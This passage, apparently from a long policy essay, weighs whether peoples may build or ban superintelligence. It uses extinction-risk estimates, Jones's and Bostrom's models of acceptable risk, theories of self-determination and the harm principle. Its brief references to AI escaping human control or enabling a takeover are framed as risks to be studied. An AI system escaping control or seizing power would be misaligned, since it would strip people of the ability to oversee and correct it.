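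Some heads of laboratories have given higher numbers for vaguer events. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk of xAI put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent in February 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a figure in July 2025 but called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. Outside the companies, Geoffrey Hinton said in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. All these statements predate the incidents of 2026.

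These estimates of catastrophe express how confident somebody is after weighing arguments. An insurer can put a man's chance of dying this year at 0.2 per cent by counting deaths among many similar men, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Forecasters' past accuracy is only a limited guide to whether their estimates are right. In the 2022 tournament, both groups gave less than a 10 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but one did. That is a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show whether they rate the danger too high or too low.

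The estimates also don't measure the risk a decision-maker has to weigh, which is the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence now. That chance could be much higher, because someone who says 3 per cent by 2100 may think that superintelligence probably won't exist by then, or that governments will hold it back until it is safe. The chance that everybody dies may also be lower than the chance of losing control, since people could be permanently disempowered without being killed. Laboratory heads have interests that may bias their estimates, but it is hard to say in which direction, because a frightening estimate also makes their product sound powerful.

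These sources give a range of estimates for the risk, not a single number. It is more useful to ask how large a risk each people would have reason to accept, and then see where the answers fall within that range.

### Two peoples and one gamble

Suppose members of a people can expect to live L0 more years without superintelligence and L1 more years with it, unless building it causes a catastrophe that kills everyone at once. If the chance of catastrophe is p, building superintelligence gives each person (1 − p) × L1 expected years, which is more than L0 only if p is below 1 − L0/L1.

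Suppose L1 is 60 years for everybody. A people with 30 years left on average gains from building superintelligence if the risk is below 50 per cent. A people with 45 years left gains only if it is below 25 per cent. At a risk of 35 per cent, the first people should want superintelligence and the second should not, although neither has made an error and they agree about the risk and the medical benefits. More research on the risk could end their dispute only by moving p below 25 per cent or above 50 per cent.

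The limits fall if people value years with diminishing returns, so that the thirtieth extra year adds less than the first. If the value of a life is the square root of its remaining years, the limits are about 29 and 13 per cent, and both peoples refuse a risk of 35 per cent. This result depends heavily on the square root. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) uses a milder rate from health economics, in which value rises roughly with years to the power 0.74. With that rate the limits are about 40 and 19 per cent, so one people again accepts the 35 per cent risk and the other refuses it.

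The gap between 30 and 45 remaining years of life is wider than the gap between most real peoples. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, but the difference in remaining years is considerably smaller because poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom argues that some difference remains.

The example also sets L1 at 60 years for both peoples. If the new medicine reached the poorer people late, or at a price most of them couldn't pay, their L1 might be only 40. Their limit would then be 25 per cent, no higher than that of the longer-lived people. A government that claims to be racing on behalf of the world's poor would therefore have to show how the poor would get the medicine.

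### Why the value of extra wealth matters

Superintelligence could also make people richer, and wealth is harder to weigh against a risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a society that chooses how long to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a fixed chance of ending the world. The society should keep running the AI as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives put at risk.

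Jones starts from American figures of about $250,000 for the value of a year of life and about $40,000 for average annual consumption, so Americans value a year of life at roughly six years' consumption. If the AI brings 10 per cent growth for a 1 per cent risk, it is worth running until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to five years' consumption. Americans have already passed that level, so in this case they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

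How long the society should run the AI at a 1 per cent risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility and often write as γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years, with consumption growing 55-fold and about a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the welfare that consumption can provide has a ceiling, and the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

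A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at adoption. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in several cases.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth a year | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but a longer life justifies a large one. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", whereas the benefit of more wealth soon reaches the ceiling. So the case for accepting a high risk depends mostly on medicine. A people that wants superintelligence mainly to grow richer has a much weaker claim to expose others to danger than one that wants it to save lives.

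The same formula gives different answers for rich and poor people. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the average American should want to stop the AI at once. For somebody who lives on half as much, a year of life is worth only two and a half years' consumption, so he should want the AI to run for a little over five years, at a total risk of about 10 per cent. This assumes that his income would grow as fast as an American's. The result is consistent with survey evidence that people in poorer countries are more hopeful about AI, though nobody has shown that this reasoning explains their hope.

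Jones acknowledges that his models leave out some things, such as the possibility that work on safety might lower the risk, which could make it best to wait. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing, and after correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found cases in which a pause was best. In Jones's models, a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies is also equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think the risk to everybody is worse, and a people, as a group, has a particular reason to think so, since it would survive the loss of a tenth of its members.

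### Bostrom on when to build

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine improves enormously. He asks what timing would be best for people who already exist.

He starts by assuming that people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they could expect to live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever. The formula from the two peoples then gives a limit of 97 per cent. With 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 33 per cent. These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, which leaves out the option most people would prefer, building it later when it is safer.

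When Bostrom adds that option, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is over nine years. If safety work doesn't reduce the risk, there is no reason to wait, and his simplest model favours launching immediately even at a 95 per cent risk. That result depends on how he values future years. When he discounts them by 3 per cent annually, launching is no longer worthwhile even at a constant 50 per cent risk.

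His formula can be applied to the two peoples, with their 30 and 45 years, assuming a limit of 60 years after success and an initial risk of 35 per cent that falls by a tenth a year. The shorter-lived people should wait about ten years, until the risk has fallen to 12 per cent, and the longer-lived people about twenty, until it is near 4 per cent. So even the shorter-lived people, who would accept the gamble over never building, would rather not take it now. Both peoples have reason to support a temporary prohibition, but they would disagree about its length.

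Bostrom's simple model probably overstates the harm of short delays, because it assumes that every person has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75 per cent of the living, less than a third of the rate in the model. Most people who have 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next five. Correcting for this would lengthen the best delays, including those for the two peoples.

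His more elaborate models separate the time before such a system exists from the time after. Safety researchers can learn much more once they have the real system to study, so he expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns. In many of these cases, the best policy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This works only if the developer can hold the finished system safely while testing it and nobody else launches first. A people that doubts either condition will find little reassurance in a pause so late in the process.

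Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less cooperative states, or by letting computing power accumulate so that progress is more abrupt when the pause ends. We should therefore not assume that a prohibition would remove the whole risk.

### What counting only the living leaves out

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, most of what people want, and whether they consent. If everyone dies, there will be no descendants, and a calculation that counts only the living gives this no weight. Haggstrom also suspects that an ordinary person would think it mad to accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life. He cites no survey, and this is a guess about a question few people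 have considered.

In the discussion under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly argued that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Another reader objected that the paper's reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on slim chances of immortality, and that nobody would be here to discuss it if they had.

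Bostrom replied that he does not hold the view he was examining. He treats concern for the living as one part of a sound ethics, which is easier to study in isolation, and thinks that voters and governments are closer to it than to concern for all possible future people. Someone on his side cited *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Stefan Schubert and colleagues. Participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly, but more people did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences. Neither side can safely claim to know what most people would want after reflection.

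In Jones's model, counting future generations favours caution only if AI does nothing for health. With unlimited consumption, γ = 2 and no medical gains, giving the future more weight cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. But in this model the death rate never changes without AI. If humanity could find the same cures more slowly by other means, building early would benefit later generations much less, and the argument for accepting more risk on their behalf would mostly fail.

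Counting life-years also leaves out objections that have nothing to do with danger. A community that values its own crafts, teaching and worship may not want to live beside machines that do everything better. Even superintelligence that is perfectly safe would impose on such a community.

### Comparing the two impositions

At a risk of 35 per cent, building gives a member of either people 39 expected years. Each member of the shorter-lived people therefore loses nine expected years if building is prohibited, and each member of the longer-lived people loses six if it is allowed. If the two peoples are equally numerous, a simple sum favours building. But the six-year loss is an average of two different outcomes, in which the person either gains 15 years or loses all 45 and everyone they know dies too. The size of the imposition depends on whether one looks at the average or at the worst case.

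A catastrophe would harm everybody, while a prohibition would mainly harm people who cannot wait for the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, which means that a prohibition imposes most on people who are already badly off. It also means that interests conflict within every people. An 85-year-old Japanese woman may have interests closer to those of a patient in Malawi than to her grandson's, unless she puts his prospects before hers, as many grandparents would.

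Extinction, unlike a prohibition, cannot be undone. Irreversible harm is a reason to move slowly even when the expected benefits are large, and Jones cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which such harm justifies delaying the adoption of a transformative technology. As a rough estimate, if a year's delay means that 0.75 per cent of people now alive die, the delay is worthwhile for today's population as a whole when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. This overstates the loss from delay, because superintelligence would not save everyone in its first year. Steady progress on safety could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for some years if the initial risk were 20 per cent, but not for even one year if it were 1 per cent.

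A permanent ban, unlike a temporary one, denies everyone the benefits for ever, and no later gain in safety can make up for that loss. But a temporary ban may become permanent without anyone having chosen it. In one scenario Bostrom describes, officials who are neither old nor ill prefer to wait a few more decades, and when those have passed, their successors prefer the same. Under a tightly enforced global ban, they would face no pressure from work continuing in another country. A delay with a fixed end, or with conditions that a developer could meet, therefore imposes much less on the peoples who want superintelligence than a ban that lasts until further notice.

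### Whose caution should count

The two peoples might also differ in how they feel about risk itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, even after deciding how much each outcome is worth. In her theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus r times the difference in value between them, where r depends on the probability of the better outcome. A cautious person might set r at the square of that probability.

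For such a person, a 65 per cent chance of 60 years is worth 0.65 × 0.65 × 60, or about 25 years, so the people with 30 years left would refuse. The limits are 29 and 13 per cent, the same as with square roots, but for a different reason. This person values later years fully but dislikes gambling for them, while the person in the square-root calculation thinks later years matter less.

In *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak argues that when we choose for someone else, we should use that person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A mountain guide, for example, should take a stranger by the safer path unless the stranger has said he enjoys danger. If the principle extends to peoples, a builder who has not asked the farmer in Senegal how he feels about risk may not assume that the farmer would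 take the gamble.

The principle helps less when peoples' attitudes to the risk are known and conflict. A people that has clearly chosen to accept the risk also has a claim to have its attitude used, and a single decision cannot follow both attitudes. Giving the decision to the most cautious people would be a new principle, and it would let one people's temperament determine what medicine everyone else can get.

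A cautious person also needs a safe option to choose, and the surgery comparison suggests that there isn't one. Imagine a hospital ward where half the patients will die within weeks and the rest will live another 60 years, and nobody knows who is in which half. They have 30 years left on average, the same as the first people. If superintelligence could cure them in time, building it at a 35 per cent risk would raise each patient's chance of living another 60 years from 50 to 65 per cent. Every patient should prefer that for himself, however cautious he is.

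Few populations are in the position of that ward, but the reply shows that the case for caution depends on whose risk is at issue. A dying patient is at risk whether or not superintelligence is built. A people normally outlives its members, so ordinary mortality does not threaten its survival, but a catastrophe would end it. If caution is owed to individuals, it can favour building superintelligence for some of them, but if it is owed to peoples as continuing communities, it favours waiting, at least until the danger from superintelligence is no greater than the other dangers to their existence.

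## Deciding what self-determination entitles an objecting people to

Peoples who object to either decision can appeal to self-determination, which protects a people as a continuing community as well as its individual members. Governments wrote self-determination into international law mainly to end colonial rule, and the colonial cases are an uncertain guide to disputes over superintelligence. Colonised peoples wanted a known foreign ruler to leave. A people that fears superintelligence has no such ruler to expel, and a people that wants it may face a ban that most other peoples support.

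### What the law covers

Article 1(2) of the United Nations Charter (1945) makes it a purpose of the organisation to develop friendly relations "based on respect for the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples", but it does not define a people or list what others owe it. Two treaties of 1966, the covenant on civil and political rights and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, are more definite. Under their shared first article, all peoples "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development", and no people may be deprived of its own means of subsistence. *General Comment 12* (1984), by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, calls self-determination an essential condition for protecting individual rights.

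In resolution 1514, of 1960, the UN General Assembly condemned foreign domination of peoples and called for the transfer of power to the colonies. In resolution 2625, of 1970, it declared that peoples should determine their status without external interference and that every state has a duty to respect this. The Assembly can only make recommendations to states, but the International Court of Justice has treated resolution 1514 as a statement of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

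None of these texts settles whether one people violates another's self-determination by creating a risk at home that also endangers the other. Objectors could argue that a foreign laboratory whose product might kill everyone is external interference. But the governments that adopted resolution 2625 were thinking of colonial rule, invasion and subversion, and the laboratory does not try to govern anybody. Builders could cite the right to pursue development freely, but that right equally protects a people that wants to develop without superintelligence.

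Practice offers little further guidance. A 2016 United Nations report on the right dealt mainly with territories that do not yet govern themselves, the use of mercenaries, and the Palestinians. An objecting people would also struggle to find a court to hear its claim. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is the only human rights treaty besides the two covenants that proclaims the right. The Human Rights Committee hears complaints from individuals, and it has declined to decide claims under Article 1 because the right belongs to peoples.

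Extending the law to a new case requires some view of why self-determination matters. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, compares three explanations of why the colonial powers had to leave: they governed unjustly, their subjects had no democratic representation, or their subjects could not regard the institutions as their own. On the first, an objecting people can complain only of a decision that treats it unjustly. On the second, a fair vote would answer the complaint. Stilz prefers the third, on which even a just decision made by a fair vote could wrong a people.

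### Being left alone

On the most familiar account, a self-determining people controls its own affairs and outsiders stay out of them. Maguire (2024) defends this account in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, arguing that fellow nationals, like friends, have a relationship that is valuable in itself, and that respecting such a relationship means letting the people in it run it. They therefore have a presumptive claim against interference, which outsiders may override only for a good enough reason.

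This account is most useful to a people that refuses a ban, because foreigners who close its laboratories or inspect its data centres are plainly interfering. Its government could add that Article 2(7) of the Charter keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. This is the American claim to sovereignty over AI in legal form. But a project that might kill people on every continent may not be essentially domestic.

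The presumption against interference gives much less to a people that refuses the risk. Its laws remain in force and its parliament continues to meet while the foreign laboratory works, until a catastrophe happens. It could reply that extinction would be the most complete form of interference. If so, the presumption protects it too, and each people can accuse the other of interfering. Non-interference works well for peoples whose affairs are separate, such as two countries with different divorce laws. It requires a boundary between one people's business and another's, and the dispute over superintelligence is about where that boundary lies.

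### Non-domination

Republican political theorists such as Pettit object to domination, which is the power to interfere with others at will, even when nobody uses that power. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him or gives him an unwelcome order, but who is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time. A law can restrain people without dominating them if they have real control over those who make and enforce it.

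*Self-determination as non-domination* (Young 2005) applied this idea to peoples. Young took as her model indigenous peoples, most of whom live among other groups and want control over their land and resources, but not a sovereign state. She argued that a right to be left alone does not protect a weak people from a strong neighbour, because the neighbour can set the conditions under which the weak one must act. She wrote that the United States arguably dominates Mexico in this way, although it seldom meddles in Mexico's internal government.

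Young kept a presumption against interference but added several duties. A people whose actions may harm outsiders must negotiate with those outsiders if asked. Peoples who share an environment should set up joint bodies in which they have equal status, and these bodies may override a people's independence to stop it from dominating another. Stronger peoples must give weaker ones the support they need to negotiate competently. A government with no AI specialists could therefore ask richer states to pay for some before talks about superintelligence began.

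On this account, a people that refuses the risk is entitled to negotiate with the builder and to have an equal place in the body that regulates the project, but not to a veto. It has a complaint even if the system works perfectly, because a state that controlled a superintelligence could dictate to everyone else whenever it liked. A people that refuses a ban is also entitled to an equal place in the joint body. If that body adopts a ban over the people's objections, it does not necessarily dominate them, but two powers would if they wrote the ban and could waive it for themselves.

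Young designed her joint bodies for neighbours who deal with each other constantly. Israelis and Palestinians, her main example, share water, workers and a natural environment, so a group that loses one negotiation can hope to win the next. A people outvoted on an irreversible decision cannot reverse the result in a later negotiation. Young also opposed nationalism and its principle of sovereignty because she thought they excluded outsiders and oppressed people inside. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* disputes her opposition, arguing that her own case for group autonomy seems to lead to nationalism, especially for indigenous peoples. A small people that expects larger ones to control the joint body has a reason to keep its sovereignty as a defence.

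### What peoples would agree to

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked which rules peoples would choose if their representatives did not know how large, strong or rich their people was. He thought they would agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties, avoid intervention, fight only in self-defence, honour human rights, and help societies too poor or disorganised to sustain decent institutions. These rules protect both democracies and "decent" peoples, which are not democratic but are peaceful, respect basic rights and consult their members. Rawls added that no people may exercise self-determination by subjugating another.

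Rawls did not discuss superintelligence, but the representatives in his method have to protect their people's independence, security and institutions. Extinction would destroy all of these, while great wealth would add little to them. So a representative who did not know whether her people would be among the few building superintelligence would probably forbid any people to expose the others to a substantial risk of extinction without their agreement. Rawls's method therefore strongly supports a people that refuses the risk.

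Rawls's account gives less support to a people that refuses a ban. He imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrialises and saves while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and he thought it owed the second nothing. On his view, peoples are entitled to what they need for decent institutions, but not to be rich. Other countries could meet that need with money and existing medicines. A people that never agreed to the ban could still point to Rawls's principle that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them. A defender of the ban would have to answer that this people would have agreed behind the veil of ignorance, but Simmons objects that hypothetical agreement is not agreement.

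Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, critics of Rawls, argue that a fair choice of global rules must represent persons rather than peoples. If representatives had to consider each person's remaining years of life, they could not dismiss the value of new cures so easily. They would again have to decide how much risk to accept for longer lives.

### Stilz on shared political will

Stilz grounds self-determination in each person's interest in directing their own life, but she denies that a vote secures that interest. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, she imagines friends at a large dinner voting on what one of them will eat. He would have more control if he ordered for himself. In a global democracy, a person would share power with billions of others and would live under the majority's choices whenever they were in the minority.

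Stilz argues that people need a shared political will, meaning a commitment to a joint enterprise and to certain ways of running it. She often disagrees with her university colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if the dean imposed the candidate she preferred. A vote among people who share no enterprise lacks this value. Suppose that after 1945 the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany following a referendum in which Americans greatly outnumbered Germans. Stilz holds that the annexation would have been illegitimate even though the Germans would have had equal votes. A worldwide referendum on superintelligence could have the same defect for any small people on the losing side.

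Stilz holds that a people may not make decisions that significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights. She also told Morales-Gálvez, in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, that a just international system should protect people's claims to the regions they rightfully occupy. A people that refuses the risk of superintelligence therefore has a strong claim to protection, but not necessarily to a vote. Stilz prefers international courts or regulators to a vote. In her example, factories in Peru pollute Bolivia. Thirty million Peruvians could outvote ten million Bolivians and continue polluting, so a commission that heard the Bolivians' case might protect them better. With superintelligence, the side imposing the risk would probably be the smaller one, because any one builder's citizens are a minority of humanity. A builder that feared a hostile majority might then be the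 one to prefer a court.

A people that objects to a ban must still accept it if basic justice for others depends on it. Stilz says that peoples may be required to join global institutions only for this reason, and gives climate change and refugees as examples. Preventing a serious risk of extinction would surely qualify, but protecting a rival country's companies would not. The mere fact that a people's decision affects outsiders would not qualify either. The Navajo Nation, for example, may choose the language of its schools even if textbook salesmen lose money. So a community that dislikes living beside perfectly safe superintelligence would have to show that it was losing something basic justice protects.

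A worldwide decision about superintelligence could avoid the conflict between peoples if humanity were a single people deciding together. Abizadeh holds that the self-determination of separate democracies derives from that of a global one. On Stilz's account, though, a people exists only once its members cooperate through common political institutions and value doing so, and humanity has not done this. David Miller argues that theories like hers cannot determine who counts as a people without tacitly relying on the political identities they are meant to do without. If a people also needs a shared identity, humanity is even further from being one. So a worldwide decision might be fair, but it would not yet be collective self-rule.

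### A right to act and a right to refuse

Self-determination can mean a people's right to act, by pursuing the development it has chosen, or its right to refuse, which protects it from other peoples' choices. Those who want superintelligence usually claim the right to act, and those who fear it usually claim the right to refuse, but either side can claim both.

Peoples cannot all have a right to act that others must respect, nor can they all have a right to refuse. Suppose that Brazil wanted to build superintelligence and Japan wanted a world without it. If both had the right to act, Brazil could build superintelligence and Japan could pursue a future without it, but only one of them could succeed. If both had the right to refuse, Japan could stop Brazil by refusing the risk, but Brazil could also refuse the ban, which would prevent Japan from stopping it.

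Every people can have a right to act if this means only that a people does nothing wrong by trying, just as two footballers may both try for the same ball. But if Brazil has only this kind of right, nobody has a duty to let it succeed, and Japan may obstruct it.

Every people can also have a right to refuse if the right covers only one kind of imposition. A right to refuse extinction risks created by others would let any one people prohibit superintelligence for everyone, while a right to refuse technology bans would let any people that wanted to build it do so. Either version might be correct, but its defender would need a reason besides self-determination for choosing it, such as the gravity of extinction or the value of the cures.

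### When one of many gets it wrong

Giving either right to many states also causes mistakes, even if they all care only about the common good. The unilateralist's curse, which made an error likely among ten independent laboratories, applies to states too.

If each of N states can carry out a harmful project alone, and each has an independent chance p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 states and a 5 per cent chance of error, that is about 64 per cent. If each of the 20 could instead veto a good project, with the same independent chance of wrongly doing so, the project would be blocked just as often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the two cases "formally equivalent" and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

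A majority vote would do far better in both cases. If each of 20 states has an independent 5 per cent chance of making the same error, the chance that at least 11 make it is less than one in a billion. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose that anyone able to act or block alone should hold back enough to cancel the bias. They might do so by sharing evidence, discounting their own judgment when everyone else disagrees, or deferring to a vote while keeping their own opinion.

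Very few states could build superintelligence soon, because it takes enormous amounts of money, electricity and advanced chips. If only three could, the chance of a wrong decision to go ahead would fall to 14 per cent, although it would rise again if each state had several laboratories that it did not control. Any state, however, could use a veto. If all 193 members of the UN had one, and each misused it only 1 per cent of the time, they would block a good project 86 per cent of the time. A universal right to refuse is therefore much more likely to cause an error than a right to act that only three states can use. But its errors are easier to correct, because a state can withdraw a veto, though too late for people who have died in the meantime.

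States' errors would also overlap, as the laboratories' would. Suppose each state still has a 5 per cent chance of error, including a 3 per cent chance that misleading evidence fools all of them together. With 20 states, this overlap weakens the curse by lowering the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead from 64 to about 36 per cent. But it also weakens the best remedy, a vote, which can no longer reduce the chance of a mistake below 3 per cent because misleading evidence would fool the majority too.

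The model assumes that the project has one true value for everyone, which is doubtful for superintelligence. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a people with an average of 30 years of life left and a people with 45 can agree on every fact and still want different decisions. If the people with 45 years left refuse for this reason, their refusal is not a mistake, and better evidence would not remove it. A vote could still choose between the two peoples, but it would be settling a conflict of interests.

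It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among states capable of building superintelligence leaves out those that could have developed the capacity but stopped because they thought building it was a bad idea. The remaining voters would lean towards going ahead. They consider giving a vote to everyone affected, and they doubt that a state should have one if it intends to ignore the result, for example by building superintelligence whatever the others decide.

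The usual objection is that mavericks have often been right to defy the consensus, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history overall. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues would probably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, relies heavily on this concession. But history is a poor guide to extinction, since nobody would have survived to record a maverick who caused it. The objection is stronger against a veto, because one stubborn objector could have blocked many of the reforms that people now admire.

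### Whether building can be an exercise of self-determination

Some opponents of superintelligence argue that self-determination doesn't entitle any people to build it, because building it threatens the self-determination of every people. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues along these lines in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He expects that nobody could control such a system and that it would strip all states of their sovereignty, so he concludes that real British sovereignty over AI requires a prohibition. Mill argued similarly that freedom gives a man no right to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end his freedom.

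Better control over the system would not fully answer this argument, because a people with perfect control of its system could still end every other people's independence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists a takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the machines.

The best reply is that peoples may exercise self-determination in ways that endanger or even end it. The General Assembly accepted in resolution 2625 that a people can exercise the right by freely joining another state, after which it is no longer independent. Peoples have also fought wars of liberation that they might have lost. Browne also treats loss of control as nearly certain, while a builder might put the chance at 1 per cent. If any chance of ending another people's independence disqualified a policy, no state could keep a large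 nuclear arsenal, and Browne does not say that Britain should give up its own.

A people may choose to risk its own independence, but that choice alone does not entitle it to risk anyone else's. Norwegians may vote to merge their country with Sweden, for example, but they may not vote Denmark into the merger. Building superintelligence puts other peoples' independence at risk too, so the builders' own choice cannot fully justify it. They might still argue that the risk is small enough or the benefit to everyone large enough. They might also argue that a rival is about to build superintelligence and would then dominate them. This last argument is a serious appeal to self-determination, but it would support a ban that binds the rival at least as well as it supports a race.

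### Whether a ban takes away a people's control of its development

The corresponding argument against a ban is that a people denied a transformative technology no longer controls its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They mention medical advances that greatly extend healthy life and enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. They also recommend that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to the most advanced AI to prevent power from becoming concentrated. A people that other countries barred from all this could reasonably argue that little remained of its right to pursue its development freely.

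The complaint has a colonial precedent. In the Iron Act of 1750, the British Parliament barred Americans from building new steel furnaces while British manufacturers continued to build theirs. The Americans lost nothing they already had, but another people had decided what kind of economy they could develop.

The best reply is that a people can control its development without having every possible means of development. Under a ban on superintelligence, it would still choose its own schools, taxes, industries and religion, and could use ordinary AI to run its hospitals. The covenants protect a people's own means of subsistence, and no people now depends on superintelligence for subsistence. The Iron Act was objectionable largely because it restricted colonial manufacturers but not British ones, and because the colonists had no vote in Parliament. A ban that bound every country equally, and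 that every people had helped to make, would avoid both faults.

This reply is convincing if the ban is temporary and narrowly defined. It is weaker if the ban is permanent, because that would close the option to every later generation, and weaker still if inspectors treat much of ordinary computing as a step towards superintelligence. A poor people could also point out that countries with good hospitals can more easily do without new cures.

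Building superintelligence might reduce peoples' control over their development too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare very rapid technological change to living through a normal century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments would still need months to debate a law while the economy changed radically. A people that had asked for superintelligence so that it could choose its own future might lose most of its choices before it could consider them.

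## Testing a decision to build against the claims of those put at risk

A people that fears superintelligence can object that somebody else's project might kill its members. This complaint doesn't depend on a right to self-determination, which the builders can claim too. By ordinary moral standards, neighbours are entitled to stop a man from filling his cellar with fireworks, even before a fire starts. But people also endanger each other whenever they drive, and hardly anyone thinks a driver needs permission from every pedestrian. Whether a decision to build wrongs the peoples who object depends largely on which of these cases it resembles.

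### What the harm principle covers

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill allowed society to use power over a person only "to prevent harm to others", not for his own good. But society may act before the harm occurs, since Mill wrote that "a definite risk of damage" to a person or to the public takes a case out of the province of liberty.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should generally decide for themselves which dangers to take on. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him. But once he knows about the danger, the choice should be his, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. By the same reasoning, a farmer in Senegal is the best judge of what he would risk his life for, and an engineer in California cannot make that judgment for him.

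Under the principle, not every loss is a reason to interfere. In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg counted something as a harm in the relevant sense only if it sets back a person's interests and wrongs that person. A baker who loses customers to a better baker is set back but not wronged. Consent removes the wrong, so a boxer who agreed to fight isn't wronged by a punch, even if it hurts him badly.

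Feinberg also applied the principle to danger, holding that the law may step in at a lower probability of harm when the harm would be graver, and that people should tolerate more danger when the conduct is more valuable. Building superintelligence risks extinction, which is about as grave as a harm can be, but it could also be about as valuable as any conduct if it led to a cure for most diseases. Feinberg's rule therefore doesn't settle whether building it is permissible. That makes consent more important, because people who consented would not be wronged even if the danger were large.

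### Whether a risk is a harm before anything happens

Suppose the builders take a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and nobody dies. It is not obvious that they did anything to a farmer who has never heard of AI. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that they did, because anyone who bets on something that could destroy the world risks the lives of people like the farmer, even if the result is good.

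The legal philosopher Finkelstein (2003) defends this view more carefully in *Is risk a harm?*. Her examples are a driver who speeds down a street where children are playing, a doctor who operates drunk, and a pilot who flies a full plane without enough sleep. She holds that they harm the people they endanger even if nobody is hurt, because avoiding serious danger is itself one of a person's interests. A patient who wakes up healthy and learns that the surgeon was drunk may well feel that something bad has happened to him.

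Courts have mostly required more than that. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that judges and scholars often treat actual harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law under which people sue those who injure them. With this requirement, tort law could never protect the farmer from extinction. He would have no injury to sue over if the project succeeded, and there would be no court if it killed everybody. A law could protect him only if it applied before the launch.

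Finkelstein also faces good philosophical objections. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines that Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, who never notices. He accepts that Beth plausibly wrongs Adam but denies that the risk harms him, because a probability cannot interfere with a person's interests as a broken leg does. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, reaches a similar conclusion about risk in the statistical sense, meaning how often people in someone's position die. He argues that if the law requires harm, imposing such a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime.

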